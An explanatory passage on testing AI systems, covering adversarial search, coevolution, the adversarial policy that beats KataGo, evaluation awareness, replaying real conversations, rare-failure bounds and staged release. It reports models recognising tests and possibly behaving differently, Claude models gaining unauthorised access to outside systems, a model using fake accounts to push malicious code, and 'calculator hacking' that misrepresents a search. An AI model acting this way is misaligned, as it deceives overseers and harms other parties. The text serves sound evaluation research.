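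Claude Opus 4.6 came first of ten models on the usual one-sided test but fourth on the paired score. The one-sided score was too high for all ten models. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters had largely agreed.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, shows how a right answer can mislead. In a separate experiment, it was the only one of seven models that correctly said to drive to the car wash. But when the researchers varied the distance, its preference changed much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car is irrelevant. Its initial preference for walking was weak, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer.

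*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) altered the statements in miniF2F, a set of 244 mathematics problems for programs that write computer-checked proofs. Four such programs had all solved 83% of the originals, yet they failed on altered versions of some problems they had solved. Altering a problem can also make it harder, which may be the only reason for some of these failures.

### Letting a program look for failures

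An automatic search can find a model's failures without a theory of which shortcut the model uses. Jia and Liang tried a search that starts by adding ten random common words to the end of the paragraph the model is asked about. It goes through the added words one at a time, tries about 20 other common words and every word from the question in its place, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score most. The added text is gibberish, but it reduced the average F1 score of four models from about 76 to 7.

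Researchers in evolutionary computation have long let the tests improve along with the programs. In 1990 Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that each swap two numbers if they are in the wrong order. He also evolved a second population, made up of lists to sort, in which a list scored well if the networks failed on it. As the networks improved, harder lists replaced the easy ones. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method, *competitive coevolution*, in which one population contains solutions and the other contains tests.

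Hillis's networks had a fixed standard to meet, since a sorting network either sorts every list or doesn't. In a game, or a contest between attackers and defenders, a player's score depends on the opponents. If both sides improve equally, their scores don't change. If one side's score rises, either that side has improved or its opponents have got worse.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain how two populations can keep beating their current opponents without getting anywhere:

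1. Population 1 uses strategy A, which beats strategy B, used by population 2.
2. Population 2 switches to C, which beats A.
3. Population 1 switches to D, which beats C.
4. Population 2 returns to B, which beats D.
5. Population 1 returns to A, and the cycle starts again.

Every switch improves results against the current opponent, but after four switches both populations are back where they started. This can happen whenever superiority is *intransitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population can also lose the ability to beat an opponent it no longer meets, or specialise in beating only some opponents.

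Keeping an archive of past champions as opponents prevents forgetting, but evolution can overfit the archive. In an earlier experiment that Simione and Nolfi cite, robots that evolved against an archive kept improving against its members, yet were less effective than robots that evolved without one. Simione and Nolfi's remedy works like a validation set. They keep 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots, evolve ten from one side against ten from the other, and then test the evolved robots against all 80 opponents. They discard any robot that improved against the ten but got worse against the rest. Their robots made long-term progress, including against opponents from other generations.

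Language models can now write both the tests and the programs being tested. In Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues' *COvolve* (2026), GPT-5.2 writes mazes and driving scenarios that the current programs fail, then writes programs to handle them. To prevent forgetting, the system keeps the old programs and chooses among them at random, with probabilities that maximise the average success rate in the environment where it is lowest. Suppose program 1 solves maze X 90% of the time and maze Y 20% of the time, while program 2 solves them 30% and 80% of the time. Keeping only program 2 would leave a 30% success rate on maze X. Choosing program 1 with probability 5/12 and program 2 with probability 7/12 gives an average of 55% on both mazes. This guarantee covers only the mazes generated so far.

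### Averaging over random opponents

To measure how good a player is in general, one has to specify the population of opponents. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) describes a measure by Chong, Tino and Yao called *generalisation performance*, a strategy's average score over all possible test strategies. There are usually far too many test strategies to play, so Chong, Tino and Yao estimate the average from a random sample.

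Chebyshev's inequality gives the sample size. For the average of n independent scores with variance σ², the chance of an error of ε or more is at most σ²/(nε²). Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, which occurs when half are 0 and half are 1. Therefore

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 1/(4nε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 1/(4n × 0.0025) must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 2,000 opponents. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier to plan test sets, requires only about 740 for the same guarantee. Both bounds assume that the player was fixed before anyone drew the opponents.

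The estimate applies only to the population sampled. Most random strategies are weak, so a player might beat 99% of them and still lose to every expert. Simione and Nolfi note that evolving against random opponents doesn't produce players that can beat strong ones.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to the moves KataGo's network favoured, but not to the network's weights.

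The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After the researchers blocked it, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, this adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

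The adversary beat KataGo but played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle like the one in coevolution. KataGo had improved for years by playing copies of itself, but their shared style of play seldom exposed the weakness that the adversary exploited. The same attack also beat other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to carry it out without a computer.

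Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training games, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the new version, that adversary won up to 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy.
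- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained adversary and defender in turn. The final defender lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
- **A different kind of network.** A program based on a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

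A defender's results against known attacks thus poorly predicted its results against new ones, as with the reading model that Jia and Liang retrained. Defence still had some effect. The nine-round defender was harder to beat when it searched further ahead, and the new adversary needed much more computation to beat it.

### Seen and unseen opponents

In Li, Ge and colleagues' *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), language models evolved programs to play capture the flag between two teams of three boats. The researchers compared three systems, running each three times for 400 rounds. They tested the final programs in 20 games against each of ten opponents, five of which were held out. The table gives average win rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model.

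| System | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| FAMOU | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |

ShinkaEvolve would have looked like the best of the three systems if they had been judged only on seen opponents. FAMOU, the researchers' own system, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents and gives more weight to whichever opponent is hardest to beat. FAMOU and ShinkaEvolve may have scored lower on unseen opponents simply because those opponents were stronger, but all three systems faced the same ones. Even if stronger opponents explain FAMOU's entire drop, ShinkaEvolve's drop was 0.312 larger.

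Five opponents are too few to support a claim about opponents in general. With n = 5, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of error of 1 at 95% confidence, which rules out no win rate between 0 and 1. More games against the same five would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of opponents. FAMOU also used more computation than the other systems, so its advantage may not come entirely from the changing pool.

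### What random and adversarial tests estimate

A random sample of cases gives an estimate of how often a model fails in the population sampled. Such a sample, like the 2,000 cases used to judge evolved programs, can easily miss rare failures, but if a model passes all 2,000, its failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

An adversarial search can prove that failures exist, but it can't measure how common they are. Fifty failures picked from a million candidates might represent half of what users ask or almost none of it. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because a better search might find failures. The four reading models that Jia and Liang studied most closely averaged 31 under their main test and 7 under the automatic word search, and neither figure is a lower limit on the models' performance. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which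 can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that the model has it.

Failures found by adversarial tests may never matter in practice if they only occur by accident. Ordinary users are unlikely to append ten words of optimised gibberish to a Wikipedia paragraph, though unrelated chat history is common. Developers can estimate the effect of accidental failures by multiplying how often a condition occurs by how much it lowers the score. If 10% of requests contain distracting text that lowers accuracy by 30 points, overall accuracy falls by 3 points. This estimate doesn't hold when somebody wants the model to fail, because an attacker can make a rare condition occur every time. For example, anyone who has learned the ring attack on KataGo can use it in every game, even though random opponents would almost never play it.

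Another objection is that a failure may be specific to the model attacked. Jia and Liang tested this by giving each model the distractions they had built for the others. The BiDAF ensemble, one of their four models, scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs. The table compares its scores on distractions built for it with its scores on those built for another model, Match-LSTM.

| Type of distraction | Aimed at the BiDAF ensemble | Aimed at Match-LSTM |
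|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Optimised gibberish | 2.7 | 60.9 |

The misleading sentences worked almost as well on a model they weren't chosen for, which suggests that both models had the same weakness. Much of the gibberish's effect was specific to the model it targeted. A ranking based on cases selected to defeat one model is also unfair to that model, because the cases are bound to target its particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise experts to write contrast sets without looking at any model's answers. Developers can still use the failures found by attacking a model to repair it, provided they test the repair with a new attack.

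## Testing systems for open-ended deployment

A search for failures still produces a fixed list of cases, but users of a chat assistant or coding agent make requests that nobody anticipated and react to what it does. The table compares such a system with the median task.

| | Median of three numbers | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a population to sample? | Yes, about eight million known inputs | Only past use, since next month's requests don't exist yet |
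| Can someone score the outcome? | Yes, exactly | Often only by judgement, and some harm appears late or goes unreported |
| Do inputs respond to the system? | No | Yes. Users rephrase and probe, and an agent's actions change the files it reads next |
| Do conditions drift? | No | Yes. Users, tools and instructions change |
| Can the system tell a test from real use? | No, the three numbers look the same either way | Often |

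If a system can recognise a test, realistic-looking cases don't show how it behaves elsewhere. This problem is older than language models.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, evolve to cope with high mutation rates. As Lehman and colleagues recount, organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and therefore replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study resistance to harmful mutations without this advantage, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication:

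1. Pause the system whenever a mutation occurs.
2. Put the mutant alone in a test environment and measure how fast it replicates.
3. Delete it if it is faster than its parent. Otherwise return it to the population.

Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment gave every mutant the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. A mutant that made no copies during the test couldn't test as faster than its parent, so it went back to the population and replicated quickly there. The test failed because it relied on organisms behaving the same way on its fixed inputs as on ordinary ones.

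Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because the organisms now performed the advantageous tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria was still assuming that one trial was enough to show how an organism behaves.

Repeating the test would have helped only if the behaviour was frequent. An organism that performs a task with probability r in each trial passes k independent trials with probability (1 − r)^k. The chance of passing five trials is 3% for an organism that performs the task half the time, but 77% for one that performs it 5% of the time.

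In the end, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, and removed any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because there was no longer a separate test for the organisms to recognise. A fast organism also did little damage before he removed it, but developers can't assume the same of a system that can send money or delete data.

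### Can language models recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from evaluations and which from real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work (guessing gives 0.5).

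Li and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. First, Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUC by up to 0.08. Second, all the models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, so they may partly be relying on recognising the writer. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, when it should have explained none.

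On 746 newer transcripts, 12 models had AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models beat its predecessors.

These figures measure what a model can detect when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. What a model writes while it works gives a lower limit, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six models. Yet in over 93.9% of samples, the models' text showed no awareness of a test. The classifiers may have picked up other differences between exam questions and chats, so their success doesn't prove that the models regarded the prompts as tests.

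### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. If it behaves differently, it is not necessarily trying to deceive. Ofria's organisms behaved differently in tests without having any intentions, and a language model may take more risks in a test because it classifies the situation as unreal.

A model's belief that it is being tested can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A model that believed its instructions would have been mistaken about where it was, which is different from hiding its behaviour from testers.

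Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe growing awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

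cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look too safe. If it is more reckless, the audit makes it look too dangerous. The 43% figure is compatible with either.

Steering experiments can measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. Researchers find a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies this awareness, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally and in 8% with the pattern suppressed. If suppression affects only test awareness, the ordinary result understates misbehaviour by a factor of four. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar strength is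 a useful control, because any disturbance might change behaviour. Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models.

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Unless this effect is measured, even a good result is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test.

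### Replaying real conversations

Many tests are easy to spot because they contain exam-style questions or ask for a file called solution.py. Real requests have fewer such cues. In 2025 OpenAI described *production evaluations*, which replace the last reply in a real conversation with one from the model under test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, develop this into a forecast:

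1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count each known kind.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

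To check whether replays look like tests, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, replayed conversations and traditional evaluations. They then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 search the replies for three signs of awareness of being tested.

| | Real use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
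| Model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The rates for replayed conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. A model that misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, and judged as accurately as GPT-5.2 did when asked, would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations and at least 86% of replayed ones, but in at most 1.1% of traditional tests.

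Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially.

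The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. When they replayed conversations in the same software and changed only which model had supplied the earlier part, no rate differed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

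A replay also has limits that better software can't remove. It stops after one reply, so the user can't react to that reply, although preliminary trials with more turns did not improve the forecasts much. Old conversations can't include requests that people will make only when a more capable model exists. Conditions change while a model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

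Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart, though a more capable model might.

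Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could predict rates of misbehaviour. Of the predicted rates, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with agents than for the others.

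### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure?

A representative sample can still be too small to contain a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A widely used system could still fail many times at that rate, as the last column shows.

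| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

Sheahan and Carroll had about 100,000 replayed conversations for each model, so a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

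A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. One failure in three million trials is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6 per million. Lowering the bound to one in a million again takes 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure.

The calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that trials are drawn independently from the deployment population, so three million rewordings of 1,000 requests provide much less evidence than three million separate requests. If the system detects that the trials are tests, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

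### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

Counting failures ignores how close a system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. The forecast goes as follows:

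1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
4. For a deployment with n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

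The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. On this scale, it means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example the factor is two:

| Worst query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
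| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |

The test would probably have produced no failures with one answer per query, but the forecast is that a larger deployment will contain a query that often elicits a harmful answer. Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

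Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less compute than sampling many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, and the bell curve did so in 72%.

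Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt or people start using a model in new ways. They also assume that the trend among the ten worst queries continues. If a model misbehaves only with access to a real bank account, and no test query provides that access, the ten worst queries would not reveal the problem. The experiments extended the trend by at most a factor of 1,000, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

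### Equal scores, different behaviour in use

Two models can do equally well on held-out data and behave very differently after release. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification* in 2020, because the available data don't determine which model is right. For example, if stars and moons always appear in their own fixed corners of an image, a network that tells them apart by shape scores the same as one that uses location, until someone moves the shapes.

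A difference between two models may also show up in the test set but be too small to notice. Suppose two pneumonia models are each right on 95% of ordinary X-rays. On images from portable scanners, model A is right 90% of the time and model B 50%.

| Share of portable images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 1% | 94.95% | 94.55% |
| New hospital, 60% | 92% | 68% |

Only ten of the 1,000 test images come from portable scanners, and the overall scores differ by less than half a point. Reporting results separately for each type of scanner and adding images from the rare type would help. If nobody knows which conditions will matter, a developer can train several models that differ only in their random seed and look for inputs on which they disagree. Disagreement shows that the training data don't determine how a model behaves on those inputs, though the models can agree and still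 be wrong.

Robots developed in a simulator have a similar problem, because the simulator's physics is only an approximation. Lehman and colleagues describe swimming creatures evolved by Karl Sims that moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used the Euler method, which advances in small time steps and assumes that speed and force stay constant during each one. For a mass on a spring that oscillates at angular frequency ω, a time step of Δt multiplies the energy by

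1 + (ωΔt)²

when it should leave the energy unchanged. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow oscillation (ω = 1 per second) gains about 1% in energy over one second. A rapid one (ω = 10) gains 170%. Fast twitching is therefore a source of free energy in the simulator and would gain a physical robot nothing.

In a later project, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force the simulator used to push the cells out let the robots vibrate across the floor. Shorter time steps would probably have revealed the fault. In the spring example, steps of 0.001 seconds cut the rapid oscillation's gain from 170% to about 11%. Only a physical trial can check the rest of the simulated physics.

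### Releasing in stages

No test before release can settle how a system will behave in use, so developers can continue testing during the release. They give the system to a small group, measure how often it fails, and expand access only if the failure rate stays below a limit set in advance. They also need a way to withdraw the system quickly. Like Ofria's final method, staged release measures behaviour in the real environment.

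The arithmetic of rare failures suggests how fast to expand. If N₁ conversations have passed without a serious failure, the true rate could still be 3/N₁. The next N₂ conversations could then contain about

3 × N₂/N₁

failures. After 10,000 clean conversations, a jump to 100,000 more risks about 30 failures, while another 10,000 risks about three. This assumes that later users resemble the early ones, so expansion to a new country or a new set of tools calls for a fresh start with a small group.

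Measurement has to continue after the last stage, because conditions change and some failures are new. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to find unfamiliar failures from users' responses. Williams and colleagues rerun their graders after release to check whether they had missed an important kind of misbehaviour and whether they had correctly predicted the direction and size of each change.

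Such monitoring can miss failures even when the records exist. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was not found until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

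Staged release suits failures that a developer can detect, reverse and tolerate a few times. It is a poor way to learn about catastrophic failures, because even one could be unacceptable. For those, developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system is capable of causing the harm and whether safeguards would stop it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited,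 and less because of safeguards or alignment training. A more capable model could therefore overturn their conclusion even if the evidence about its alignment were the same. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.
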